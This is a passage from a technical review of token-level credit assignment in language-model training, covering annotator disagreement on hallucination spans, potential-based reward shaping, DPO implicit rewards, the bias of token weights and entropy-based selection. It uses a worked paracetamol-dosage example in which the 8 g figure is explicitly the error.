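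Agreement is similar or lower on other kinds of text. Kasner and colleagues cite a 2019 dataset in which experts marked 18 propaganda techniques in news articles. Before the experts reconciled their marks, gamma was 0.31. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), crowdworkers marked errors in short hotel descriptions. F1 between two groups of workers was between 0.28 and 0.34, and fell to between 0.11 and 0.20 when the type of error had to match.

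The largest recent set of marks is SHEEP, introduced in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20,000 answers to questions about images, in four languages. Three people marked the hallucinations in each answer, meaning anything the image contradicts or doesn't support. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators.

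In one example, three annotators judged the same answer wrong and chose the same type of error, invention, but marked different spans. The model had stated that a black sheep was grazing and added details to support this. One annotator marked four short stretches of the answer, another marked two longer ones, and the third marked all 168 characters, although the guidelines asked for the minimum that would need to change. The three annotations had only 74 characters in common.

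### Disagreement as noise

Many researchers treat disagreement as a fault in the labels. They try to remove it with clearer guidelines, better annotator training and adjudication, in which annotators discuss a case or a senior colleague decides it. They have good evidence that much of the disagreement is error.

Schmidtová and colleagues took more precautions than most. They ran three pilot studies, recruited native speakers with good records and paid a bonus for passing two attention checks. One check used a description of a hotel in Dubai with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the 124 workers passed both. When experts from the hotel business reviewed 60 of the marked spans, 32 contained no error. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long source text marked it as false. Kasner's team rechecked 108 marks by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying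 test, and judged only 45% fully correct.

Agreement also depends on the annotators' skill. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators marked errors in translations that annotators for WMT, an annual machine translation conference, had already marked. The professionals' marks covered 90% of the errors in the WMT annotations, while the WMT marks covered only 21% of the professionals' errors. These figures suggest that the professionals found most of the errors the WMT annotators did and many more. Combining the figures into an F1 score gives 0.34, which obscures this pattern and would suggest that the two groups had very different views. Part of the 90% may be due to chance, since people who mark more text will cover more of anyone's marks, and the comparison doesn't prove that all the additional errors were real.

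Training can produce high agreement on a narrow enough task. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), pairs of native speakers compared a text with an edited version and named the type of hallucination that the edit had introduced. After a training session with a detailed protocol, their average kappa was 0.83, and they settled disagreements by discussion. But comparing the versions showed them where the change was, so they didn't have to find the error or decide where it ended. Those two steps cause much of the disagreement among annotators of ordinary text.

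### Disagreement as information

Other researchers keep the disagreement because they think some of it reflects real differences over what counts. Mickus and colleagues had people write some of SHEEP's answers, each with a deliberate mistake that the image alone would reveal. The same annotators marked these answers and the models' answers. Their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 for the human-written answers and 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers. The models' answers contain more doubtful cases, since carelessness alone can't explain a gap between answers marked by the same people.

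Ehsan and colleagues describe some of those cases. A model might correctly name the place in a photograph even though the name doesn't appear in the picture. Under SHEEP's guidelines, annotators should mark facts they can't verify from the image, but accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in view. Annotators have to judge whether a place is recognisable enough, and their judgement depends on what they know. They also differed on whether to mark a true description attached to a wrong one.

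Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition to find hallucinated spans in answers in 14 languages, built this view into its scoring. The organisers gave each character a yes-or-no label by majority vote, but they also kept the share of annotators who had marked it, which is a soft label, and scored entries against both. SHROOM-Visions, its successor for images, uses SHEEP and also keeps these shares, as Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*. If $m$ people annotate an answer, the label for character $c$ is

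$$r_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\text{annotator } j \text{ marked } c].$$

A competing system gives every character a probability $\hat r_c$, and one of its three scores is the rank correlation between $\hat r$ and $r$. It does well on this score if it ranks characters that more people marked above those that fewer people marked. The best systems in 2026 reached an average correlation of 0.58 across the four languages. A separate overlap score captures less of the annotators' disagreement, because it counts a character as hallucinated if anyone marked it.

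Schmidtová's team, whose crowdworkers provide good evidence that disagreement can be noise, also used disagreement as a measure of doubt in another part of the same project. About 20 people who had passed a check judged each of 120 hotel descriptions. The researchers then tested automatic measures by how well they predicted the percentage of people who had found a hallucination. The two approaches are consistent because the team removed people who hadn't read the text properly before treating the remaining disagreement as doubt.

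The two readings fit different disagreements. A reference book can settle whether 8 g exceeds the daily limit, so an annotator who accepts the figure has made a mistake. Whether to mark "8" or "8 g" is mostly a matter of convention. A rule could settle it without proving anyone wrong, though SHEEP shows that people don't always follow such rules. Judgements of severity depend more on who the annotator imagines reading the text and what that reader could lose. Averaging those judgements, or having a supervisor choose one, would discard information that anyone concerned with stakes needs.

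Some disagreement over severity is surely also due to carelessness. Having the same people rate the same errors again after a few weeks would help separate slips from real differences of opinion, which should be more likely to persist.

Even if people agreed perfectly on which spans contain errors, that would not settle how much each error matters. Of the 60 hotel spans the experts reviewed, 13 contained errors that customers were unlikely to complain about, 13 contained errors that might bring complaints, and only 2 contained errors likely to lead to demands for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation.

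### From five annotators to token weights

Suppose five people review the answer "Paracetamol relieves pain and fever, but adults should take no more than 8 g a day." Three mark only the "8". One marks the whole clause from "adults" to "day". The fifth marks nothing and comments that the answer should have advised seeing a doctor. If each word is one token, the clause has ten tokens, and four of the five people have marked the "8".

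The table shows three ways to turn these marks into weights. Majority vote gives a token a weight of 1 if more than half the annotators marked it. Soft labels give it a weight equal to the share of annotators who marked it. The method in the last column splits one point per annotator equally among the tokens that annotator marked, then averages over the five annotators.

| | Majority vote | Soft labels | One point per annotator |
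|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Each other word in the clause | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Each word outside the clause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing advice | no token | no token | no token |
| Digit's share of the total weight | 100% | 31% | 78% |

Majority vote finds the erroneous digit but discards everything else, including the view that the whole instruction is dangerous. It is also abrupt, because if two of the people who marked the digit had overlooked it, its weight would have dropped from 1 to 0. If only one of the five were a pharmacist and the others didn't know the limit, the pharmacist's correct mark would have no effect. On SHEEP, where each answer had three annotators, a majority vote would delete at least 80% of the hallucinated characters.

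Soft labels keep the minority's marks, but they give more influence to people who mark more text. Here the annotator who marked the clause supplies 77% of the total weight, and harmless words such as "adults" and "should" together get more than twice the weight of the error. That could damage training. In tests of BALTO, the method for answers about financial documents, results became much worse when the penalty covered whole false claims instead of only the wrong words. Giving each annotator one point to divide among the words they mark mostly solves this problem. But this is only right if someone who marks a long span cares less about each word in it, which would not be true for a paragraph of dangerous instructions.

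A soft label also measures how many people noticed something, not how much harm it could do. "Adults" has a label of 0.2 because one person extended the error span to include it. If the pharmacist alone had caught the overdose, the "8" would also have a label of 0.2.

All three methods lose the fifth annotator's comment, because the missing advice has no token. Kasner and colleagues acknowledge that marking spans is poorly suited to omissions. Translators can partly avoid this by marking the source text that the translation left out, but in Almaghout's figures they still agree on omissions less often than on errors in general. A chatbot's answer usually has no source text to mark. SHEEP excludes omissions by definition, since its annotators judge only whether what the answer states is true.

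A trainer could mark the omission at the end of the answer, as Wu and colleagues did with their score for missing information. Penalising the end marker would make the model less likely to stop there, but it wouldn't teach the model what to add. To teach that, the trainer needs a better answer for the model to copy or a reward for answers that contain the missing advice.

### Language models as annotators

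Human annotators disagree with one another and are expensive, so Kasner and colleagues tested language models as a replacement. They estimated that marking 1,000 short texts costs about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. They tested six models on marking three things: errors in texts written from data such as weather forecasts, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques. On the first task, the best models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with one another. On propaganda, the best gamma was 0.16, about half the figure for the human experts.

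When the researchers checked 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, they judged 49.5% fully correct, close to the 45% for people. The samples weren't quite comparable, because the human marks came only from the first task, while half of the models' marks came from propaganda, which was harder for the models. Measured by characters, the models' correct marks overlapped with human ones by only 24% when the type of error had to match and 51% when it didn't. Low agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a model is wrong.

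Models also disagree with one another about which spans to mark, so relying on a single model only hides the disagreement. On the hotel descriptions, GPT-4o marked 258 and 298 errors in two sets of texts where human groups had marked between 144 and 176. Google's Gemma 3 marked 85 and 93, and o3-mini marked very few. The choice of model therefore also determines how strict the labels are. On the translations that Almaghout and colleagues studied, the spans marked by four models overlapped less with people's spans (0.39 to 0.44) than people's spans did with one another (0.51 for the MQM annotations).

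Models can also make the same mistake. About 60% of the supposedly Egyptian Arabic translations in Almaghout's data were in Modern Standard Arabic. The human annotators scored these zero and agreed almost perfectly. The models gave them high scores, although their instructions required a zero for the wrong variety of a language. Comparing the models only with one another would not have exposed the mistake.

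Even locating a marked span can go wrong. At least 80% of the character positions that Almaghout's models gave for their spans didn't match the quoted text, so the researchers searched for the quoted words and used the first match. If an answer reads "counting in tablets, the limit is 8, so take no more than 8 g a day" and the model quotes only "8" to mark the wrong dose, that search would mark the correct number of tablets instead.

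Using several models preserves some of the uncertainty about which spans count. Ehsan and colleagues combined five models. On average, 0.11 of the three human annotators marked a character that no model flagged, and 2.07 marked a character that all five flagged. Models and people tend to find the same passages clear or doubtful, partly because four of the models were trained on marks from the same dataset, but the correlation is only 0.39. By the paper's counts, about 45% of human marks fell on characters that no model flagged. A trainer who relied on the five models would lose those marks, whether they were slips or differences of opinion.

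The Mu-SHROOM entry in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) imitates a crowd of annotators by giving several language models different roles. The resulting soft labels look like those from people, but their spread depends on which models and roles the researchers chose. The team wants to study how the roles affect the labels and to find a scheme that handles disagreement better and takes severity into account.

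Models seem more useful as assistants to human annotators. In a 2025 experiment by Almaghout and colleagues, annotators who started from a model's marks found 1.6 errors per passage, compared with 0.5 for those who started without them. They also agreed with one another more. Some of that agreement may be artificial, since people who correct the same draft tend to keep the same marks, right or wrong. Giving each annotator a draft from a different model would show how much of the agreement remains. Almaghout's team also used a model to check the annotators. On translations from English into Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human scores barely agreed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched one round far better than the other. The researchers took this as a sign that one round was faulty and needed a closer look.

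## Whether token weights can be learned without bias

People often disagree about which words to mark, so it would be simpler to ask them only which of two whole answers is better and have an algorithm work out the token weights. Critics call such weights biased, which can refer to two separate problems. Judgements of whole answers may not contain enough information to determine what each token is worth. Even if they do, training with uneven weights may change the policy in a way that doesn't raise its expected reward.

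### What judgements of whole answers leave open

Suppose every token earns a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text before the token, and labellers judge an answer by the sum of its rewards. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each such stretch of text, and change the rewards to

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When these are added up over an answer, every $\Phi$ in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

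$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r'(s_t, y_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

If $\Phi$ is 0 for every finished answer, the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_1)$, which is the same for all answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts the same choices from $r$ and $r'$, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

Suppose a wrong limit for paracetamol costs 1 point. The answer "no more than 8 g a day" is wrong, while "no more than 4 g a day" and "no more than 8 tablets of 500 mg a day" are right. Here are three ways to place the penalty:

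| Penalty on | Reward for "8" | Reward for the last token after "8 g" | Reward for "tablets" after "8" | Total, 8 g answer | Total, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last token | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The digit | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both, equally | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |

A token's reward depends only on the text so far, so any penalty on "8" also applies to the correct answer in tablets. The reward for the later token "tablets" has to offset that penalty. In every row, a labeller prefers the 4 g answer to the 8 g answer with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$.

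In text, rewards can be redistributed among tokens in any way that preserves the totals. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix, so if two sets of token rewards give the same totals, the difference between their running sums at each prefix is a valid $\Phi$ that turns one set into the other. The comparisons therefore determine the totals, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how to divide them among tokens.

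The change from $r$ to $r'$ is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it never changes which policy is best. Apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task. Ng and his colleagues were thinking of designers who add hints to speed up learning.

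*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what different kinds of data reveal about a reward. It finds that even unlimited comparisons of complete runs can't distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. Knowing the exact score of every run doesn't resolve this ambiguity, so a program that checks final answers leaves the same ambiguity as a labeller. Labellers who never made mistakes would reveal even less, because only the frequency of their mistakes shows how much better one answer is than another. The theorems assume that those mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real labellers' mistakes probably don't.

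In theory, comparing arbitrary fragments, down to single steps, would close the gap. With text, however, a labeller would have to judge how bad "8" is in itself, ignoring what might follow. Someone asked to compare "no more than 8" with "no more than 4" would probably think about how each sentence might continue. The theorem doesn't cover judgements about the rest of the answer.

All three rows of the table have the same best policy, so a trainer who wants only that policy can use any of them. The choice of row matters to a reviewer who wants to see the error, because one row would highlight the dose and another a harmless "day".

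### Credit relative to a policy

The advantage of a token doesn't have this problem. Let $V(s)$ be the reward a fixed policy can expect from $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,y)$ the same expectation once it has chosen $y$. Shaping adds $\Phi$ at the end, which is 0, and subtracts $\Phi(s)$ at the start, so

$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'(s,y) = Q(s,y) - \Phi(s),$$

and therefore

$$A'(s,y) = Q'(s,y) - V'(s) = A(s,y).$$

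The model from the earlier example writes "4 g" nine times in ten and "8" otherwise, and after "8" it is equally likely to continue with "g" or "tablets". The three placements of the penalty then give:

| Penalty on | Reward for "8" | Expected reward after "8" | Expected reward before "8" | Advantage of "8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last token | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| The digit | −1 | +0.5 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
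| Both, equally | −0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.45 |

Judgements of whole answers therefore determine each token's credit under a given policy, but not its reward. The credit depends on the policy, just as a token's measured effect depends on which model continues the text.

A trainer doesn't need to know the true token rewards. In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that the score for the whole answer gives an unbiased policy gradient whatever the token rewards are, as long as they add up to that score. Rewards earned before a token can't depend on it, so their contribution to its gradient averages to zero, as a baseline's does. He and colleagues conclude that methods such as PPO and GRPO already learn from token-level information. However, the theorem only describes the average gradient and doesn't limit the noise,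 and GRPO also rescales the score in ways the proof doesn't cover.

The invariance holds for the quantity defined above, but not for everything called an advantage. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that the "advantages" in current training methods rarely match the classical definition, and they prefer to call them policy weights.

### What each method assumes

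Many ways of dividing a total reward among tokens can fit the same data, so a method that reports a reward for every token has to choose one. *RUDDER* (2018), an early method for tasks with delayed rewards, makes this choice explicit. It aims for rewards that make the expected future reward zero after each step, under a particular policy. Each token must then receive the whole change in the expected total when it arrives, which is its advantage. The first token also receives the total expected at the start.

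DPO makes a different choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that rewards for whole answers form classes whose members all predict the same preferences, and that DPO selects one member of each class. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend this to tokens. If the trained policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for the reward $r$ and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, then

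$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The implicit reward on the left is therefore $r$ shaped with the optimal policy's value as the potential. It is the advantage under the policy that training is supposed to reach, whereas *RUDDER* can use the policy that produced the data.

The difference is large in the paracetamol example. With the model above as the reference and $\beta = 1$, a perfectly trained DPO policy has implicit rewards of −0.35 for "8" and −0.62 for "g". With the same preferences and $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are −0.06 and −0.93. A lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference, and a better policy would still give a correct answer after "8" by writing "tablets", so nearly all of the penalty falls on "g".

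Rafailov and colleagues also looked at a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the two errors. They present this as an early, qualitative result. It fits the theory, since a well-trained policy would be unlikely to produce either phrase, but it doesn't make DPO's way of dividing reward among tokens the only one consistent with the preferences.

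Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead run an ordinary reward model on every prefix and give each token the change in the score:

$$\tilde r_t = r_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - r_\phi(x, y_{<t}).$$

The rewards add up to the score of the finished answer minus the score of the prompt alone, so the best policy stays the same. But the reward model was trained only on comparisons of finished answers. Its scores for unfinished answers are the $\Phi$ that such comparisons do not determine, so the division of reward among tokens depends on how the network generalises. If the model gives unfinished sentences low scores, for instance, the full stop will get a large reward.

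*OPPO* tries to estimate the advantage itself without extra rollouts. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, update the estimated chance of success $V_t$ after each token with Bayes' rule. In terms of odds, the update is

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \lambda_t\,\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

The token's probability when the prompt includes the correct answer approximates the numerator. The denominator is the token's ordinary probability, which reflects both successes and failures.

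That substitution can shift blame from one token to another. In the paracetamol example, 95% of answers are right. "8" appears at this point in 5.3% of right answers and in all wrong ones, so the exact ratio is 0.053, which lowers the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.5. With the ordinary probability of "8", 0.10, in the denominator, the ratio is 0.53 and the chance falls only to 0.91. Even if the numerator is exact, "8" then gets −0.04 instead of −0.45, and "g" gets −0.91 instead of −0.5.

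| Division | "8" | "g" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage under the current policy (*RUDDER*'s aim) | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.95 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | −0.35 | −0.62 | −0.97 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | −0.06 | −0.93 | −0.99 |
| *OPPO*, before its later adjustments | −0.04 | −0.91 | −0.95 |

In all four rows, the token credits add up to the outcome minus a starting value, which is a common check in papers in this area. This check can detect a wrong total, but not whether the total was divided wrongly among the tokens.

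The effect of shaping also depends on how the trainer uses the rewards. If each token receives the sum of all shaped rewards from that point on, that sum equals the original one minus $\Phi(s_t)$. The subtracted term is a baseline, so it doesn't change the expected update. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves a similar result for learners that store an estimate of $Q$. Shaping affects them in the same way as changing their starting estimates, so it can speed up learning without changing what they eventually learn.

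If each token receives only its own reward, the protection disappears. With the penalty on the last token, training would discourage the final "day" but not "8 g". A token's advantage is safe to use alone because it already includes the token's expected consequences.

### When uneven weights distort the update

Now suppose the advantages are exactly right, and a trainer multiplies each one by a weight $w$. At a given position, the average update over the tokens the policy might draw is

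$$\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\, w\, A(s,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s).$$

If the weight $w$ depends only on the prefix, it is the same for every $y$ and factors out of the sum. A positive weight then scales the expected update at that position but can't reverse it, and a weight of zero removes it. A fixed entropy threshold works this way, and so do the weights in *GRPO-λ* (2025), which depend on a token's position in the answer.

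Some distortion remains because all positions share the same parameters. If an update would improve the choice of digit but worsen the choice of opening word, the token weights determine which effect is larger. The combined update may then no longer raise expected reward, even though the weights haven't reversed the sign of any single position's contribution.

Weights that depend on the sampled token can do more damage. Suppose the model opens its answer with "Adults", "In" (as in "In grams") or "Well", with the probabilities and average final rewards shown in the table. The baseline is the mean reward, 0.495. The trainer weights each token by its surprisal, $-\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid s)$, so unlikely tokens count for more.

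Drawing token $y$ changes the logit of "Adults", the raw score behind its probability, by $wA(\mathbb{1}[y = \text{Adults}] - 0.8)$. The last two columns show this change multiplied by how often the model draws each token.

| Token drawn | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Surprisal | Push on "Adults", equal weights | Push on "Adults", surprisal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adults" | 0.80 | 0.5 | +0.005 | 0.22 | +0.0008 | +0.0002 |
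| "In" | 0.05 | 1.0 | +0.505 | 3.00 | −0.0202 | −0.0605 |
| "Well" | 0.15 | 0.3 | −0.195 | 1.90 | +0.0234 | +0.0444 |
| Total | | | | | +0.004 | −0.016 |

"Adults" is slightly better than average, so the plain update raises its logit. The weighted update lowers that logit by four times as much as the plain update raises it. Drawing "Adults" still raises its logit, but because the probabilities must sum to 1, rewarding "In" lowers the logit of "Adults", and the weights triple that effect.

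The weighted update still raises expected reward despite the reversed logit, because it moves so much probability to "In" and its overall direction is close to the plain update's (a cosine of 0.95). But a stricter rule can fail. Suppose the rewards were 0.6, 0.7 and 0, and the trainer used only tokens with a probability below 0.1. It would then train only on "In". Raising the probability of "In" would take so much from "Adults" that "Well", which always fails, would gain probability too, and expected reward would fall.

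Surprisal weights also make the baseline matter. Without any baseline, the plain expected update for "Adults" would still be +0.004, but the weighted one would be −0.17. If every token earned the same reward $c$, the plain expected update would be zero. The surprisal-weighted one would be

$$-c \sum_y \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid s) = c\, \nabla_\theta H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy. A positive reward therefore spreads the probabilities out, whether or not the tokens deserve it. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) proves a matching identity, and notes that this kind of feedback doesn't identify correct tokens. *STARE* (2026) puts the effect to use. It multiplies the advantages of tokens selected by surprisal, and derives the multiplier above which a training step raises entropy instead of lowering it.

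Supervised fine-tuning is safer in one respect, because the answer to copy is fixed. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* proves that a non-negative weight can't reverse the push towards a demonstrated token. Over many examples, though, weights that depend on the token change what the model learns to copy. If token $y$ appears with frequency $q(y)$ and has weight $w(y)$, the weighted loss is lowest when the model's probability for $y$ is proportional to $q(y)\,w(y)$. If 90% of the examples have "4" and 10% have "8", a model trained with a weight of 1 on "4" and 9 on "8" learns to write each half of the time.

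A weight can also depend on the sampled token indirectly. Many methods compute weights from the finished answer, or rescale them to sum to a fixed total. Either way, a token's weight depends on the text that follows it, which in turn depends on the token itself. Dividing by the length of the answer, as GRPO does, has the same effect.

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, estimate how much each token of a finished answer contributed to a reward model's score, using standard explanation methods such as SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. A softmax turns the contributions into shares of the score, and an outer search finds the mixture of methods that trains the best policy. They argue that this is potential-based shaping and leaves the best policy unchanged. The best policy is indeed unchanged, because the shares add up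 to the original score. But PPO credits a token only with the rewards that come after it, and here the earlier rewards also depend on that token, so leaving them out can bias the policy's updates.

When an answer is bad, the softmax can also give the smallest penalty to the token most responsible. Suppose a ten-token answer scores −1, with a contribution of −2 from a wrong digit, "8", and none from the other nine tokens. The published formula gives the "8" 1.5% of the penalty and each of the other tokens about 11%.

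Trainers can sometimes remove the bias. *PS-PPO* (2026) saves computation by training on answers cut off at random points. Because these cuts favour early tokens, it divides each remaining token's gradient by the probability that the token survives the cut. A token with a 10% chance of surviving therefore counts ten times as much when it does. The expected update is the same as for full answers, but the actual updates are noisier. The correction needs every token to have some chance of surviving, so it can't fix the bias from a rule that always drops the same tokens.

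### Why a biased update may still train better

Defenders of token weights can accept all this and reply that an unbiased update is useless if it is too noisy. *ARCA* makes this argument for language models in particular. A learned value network also adds bias to reduce noise, and the bias from token weights may be less harmful, which *ARCA* treats as a question for experiments.

Suppose one position out of 100 decides the reward, and the other 99 add equal, independent noise. Halving the weight of those 99 cuts the noise variance to about a quarter, so a trainer needs roughly a quarter as many answers for the same precision. If the rule mistakenly halves the weight of the decisive position instead, the trainer needs four times as many answers as with equal weights. Accepting the bias is therefore worthwhile only if the rule usually favors the right tokens.

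Uneven weights don't always reduce noise, either. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures an update's efficiency by dividing the square of its expected progress by its average squared size. By this measure, the surprisal weights in the example with three opening words are only 74% as efficient as equal weights, because they enlarge the updates from rare draws, which were already the noisiest. Over a whole answer, surprisal weights could still be more efficient than equal weights if they also shrank the updates at enough positions that don't matter.

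Several biased methods do train better in their developers' tests:

- *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* uses weights that depend on the sampled token, and reports higher scores than GRPO in all four settings it tried.
- *OPPO*, despite its rough denominator, gained up to 6.0 points on a set of competition problems. It also makes every token's credit agree in sign with the outcome, so a wrong estimate can't praise a token in a failed answer.
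- All the position-based variants in *GRPO-λ* improved on GRPO.
- Every version of Koo and colleagues' token rewards beat a single final reward on one dataset, but only five of nine did on another.

Singh and colleagues got less encouraging results. They cut each answer into six segments, sampled four continuations from each cut, and added the change in success rate across a segment to GRPO's shared advantage. That change is close to the true advantage. On fixed batches, the part of the update that reweighting whole answers could not produce had a cosine of 0.84 to an independent estimate, so its direction was nearly right. In training, a small amount of the extra credit made no difference beyond a margin of three points, and a large amount lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. The direction stayed accurate even as the model got worse. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimised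 the extra credit, since with the large amount it drifted about 30 times as far from its starting point as with the small amount.

In another set of runs, the same kind of credit scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated. It scored 14.3 points lower than GRPO when both used the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points lower when both trained for the same amount of time. These runs used small models on mathematics problems, but they show that achieving low bias can take more compute than the benefit justifies.

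Token weights can also change the balance between encouraging successes and discouraging failures, which has little to do with finding the right token. Decugis and colleagues varied this balance for whole answers while training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write code. Giving more weight to successes quickly made the models' output less varied, while giving more weight to failures brought fast early gains that later faded, as the changes to the model collapsed towards a single direction. The team found that the best balance changes during training. Token weights can shift the balance if they are larger on average in wrong answers than in right ones. The direction-aware method guards against this because its weights average 1 in every answer.

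Token weights can also change the size of the step. In the example with three opening words, the surprisal-weighted update is 2.5 times as long as the plain one, so the model learns faster at the same learning rate. When Singh and colleagues doubled the learning rate of plain GRPO on one small model, its accuracy rose by 1.9 points. A gain of that size from token weights could therefore come from the larger step alone, unless the baseline's learning rate was tuned just as carefully.

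## Whether cheap signals find the decisive tokens, and whether weighting them helps

Supporters of signals that take little compute, such as entropy, claim that these signals identify the tokens that decide an answer and that giving those tokens more weight trains a better model. Either claim could be true without the other. A trainer might find the decisive tokens but weight them badly, or a weighting rule might help for an unrelated reason, such as a larger training step.

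### Replacing tokens to test the signals

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested both claims, using two signals of their own alongside entropy. Their perturbation score replaces one token of a finished answer with a blank padding token and leaves the rest of the text alone. It then measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change:

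$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_{\text{final}} \,\|\, P^{(t)}_{\text{final}}\big],$$

where $P^{(t)}_{\text{final}}$ is the distribution with token $t$ blanked out. This takes one extra pass through the model for every token. Their gradient score approximates the same quantity for all tokens at once. It adds a little random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, and a single backward pass then shows how sensitive the final answer is to each one.

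To check the signals, they took 500 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. At each token of a correct answer, they swapped in the model's second most likely choice and let the model finish the answer by always choosing the most probable next token. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the original token as decisive. They then ranked the tokens by each signal and measured recall, the share of decisive tokens that ranked above a given cut-off. Both of their scores had much higher recall than entropy at every cut-off, and the perturbation score had the highest.

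This test puts entropy at a disadvantage. Suppose a model answering the paracetamol question gives "4" a probability of 0.999 and "8" nearly all of the rest. Replacing "4" with "8" makes the answer wrong, so the "4" counts as decisive, although its entropy is close to zero. Counting it is useful to a pharmacist deciding what to check, but a trainer has little to gain at a token the model almost always gets right. The test also starts from correct answers, so it misses tokens whose replacement would correct a wrong answer. It relies on one continuation per token, and replay noise alone can sometimes change that continuation.

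The perturbation score has a blind spot of its own. Li and colleagues show that if $S$ is the set of answers a checker accepts, then

$$\big|P_{\text{final}}(S) - P^{(t)}_{\text{final}}(S)\big| \le \sqrt{I_t/2}.$$

A score of 0.02 therefore means that blanking the token changes the chance of an acceptable answer by at most 0.1. This bound holds only while the later text stays fixed, so a token can decide the answer and still get a low score. Suppose the model's reasoning gives the limit as "4 g" early on and repeats it just before the answer. Blanking the first "4" has little effect, because the model can copy the second. But if the model had written "8" the first time, it would probably have repeated the 8, which could have changed the answer.

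### What entropy picks out

The usual argument for entropy is that it marks forks in the reasoning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, checked how often it does. They automatically built a list of phrases that plan a solution, such as "let's try a different approach". To do this, they took every run of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions, grouped runs with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. They counted any token inside one of these phrases as a planning token.

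Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others may only have marked places where the model could have phrased the same thing differently.

The 10% figure is weaker evidence against entropy than it seems. If 3% of an answer's tokens are planning tokens, they can make up at most a tenth of the top 30% by entropy, even if all of them rank there. A trainer who selects by entropy will therefore get mostly other tokens, but entropy may still help identify the planning tokens. The definition of a planning token also depends on which phrases are common, and nobody tested the effect of replacing these tokens. The best evidence that planning matters comes from the resampling experiments in *Thought Anchors*, where sentences that set a plan had some of the largest effects.

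*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a different test, in which researchers deleted part of a model's reasoning and asked it to answer from the rest. If entropy identifies the important content, keeping the sentences with the highest entropy, or those with the lowest, should preserve more accuracy than keeping random ones. The researchers tested six models on a mathematics competition and a set of logic puzzles. Keeping high-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones in all 12 combinations, and keeping low-entropy sentences did better in only two, by small margins.

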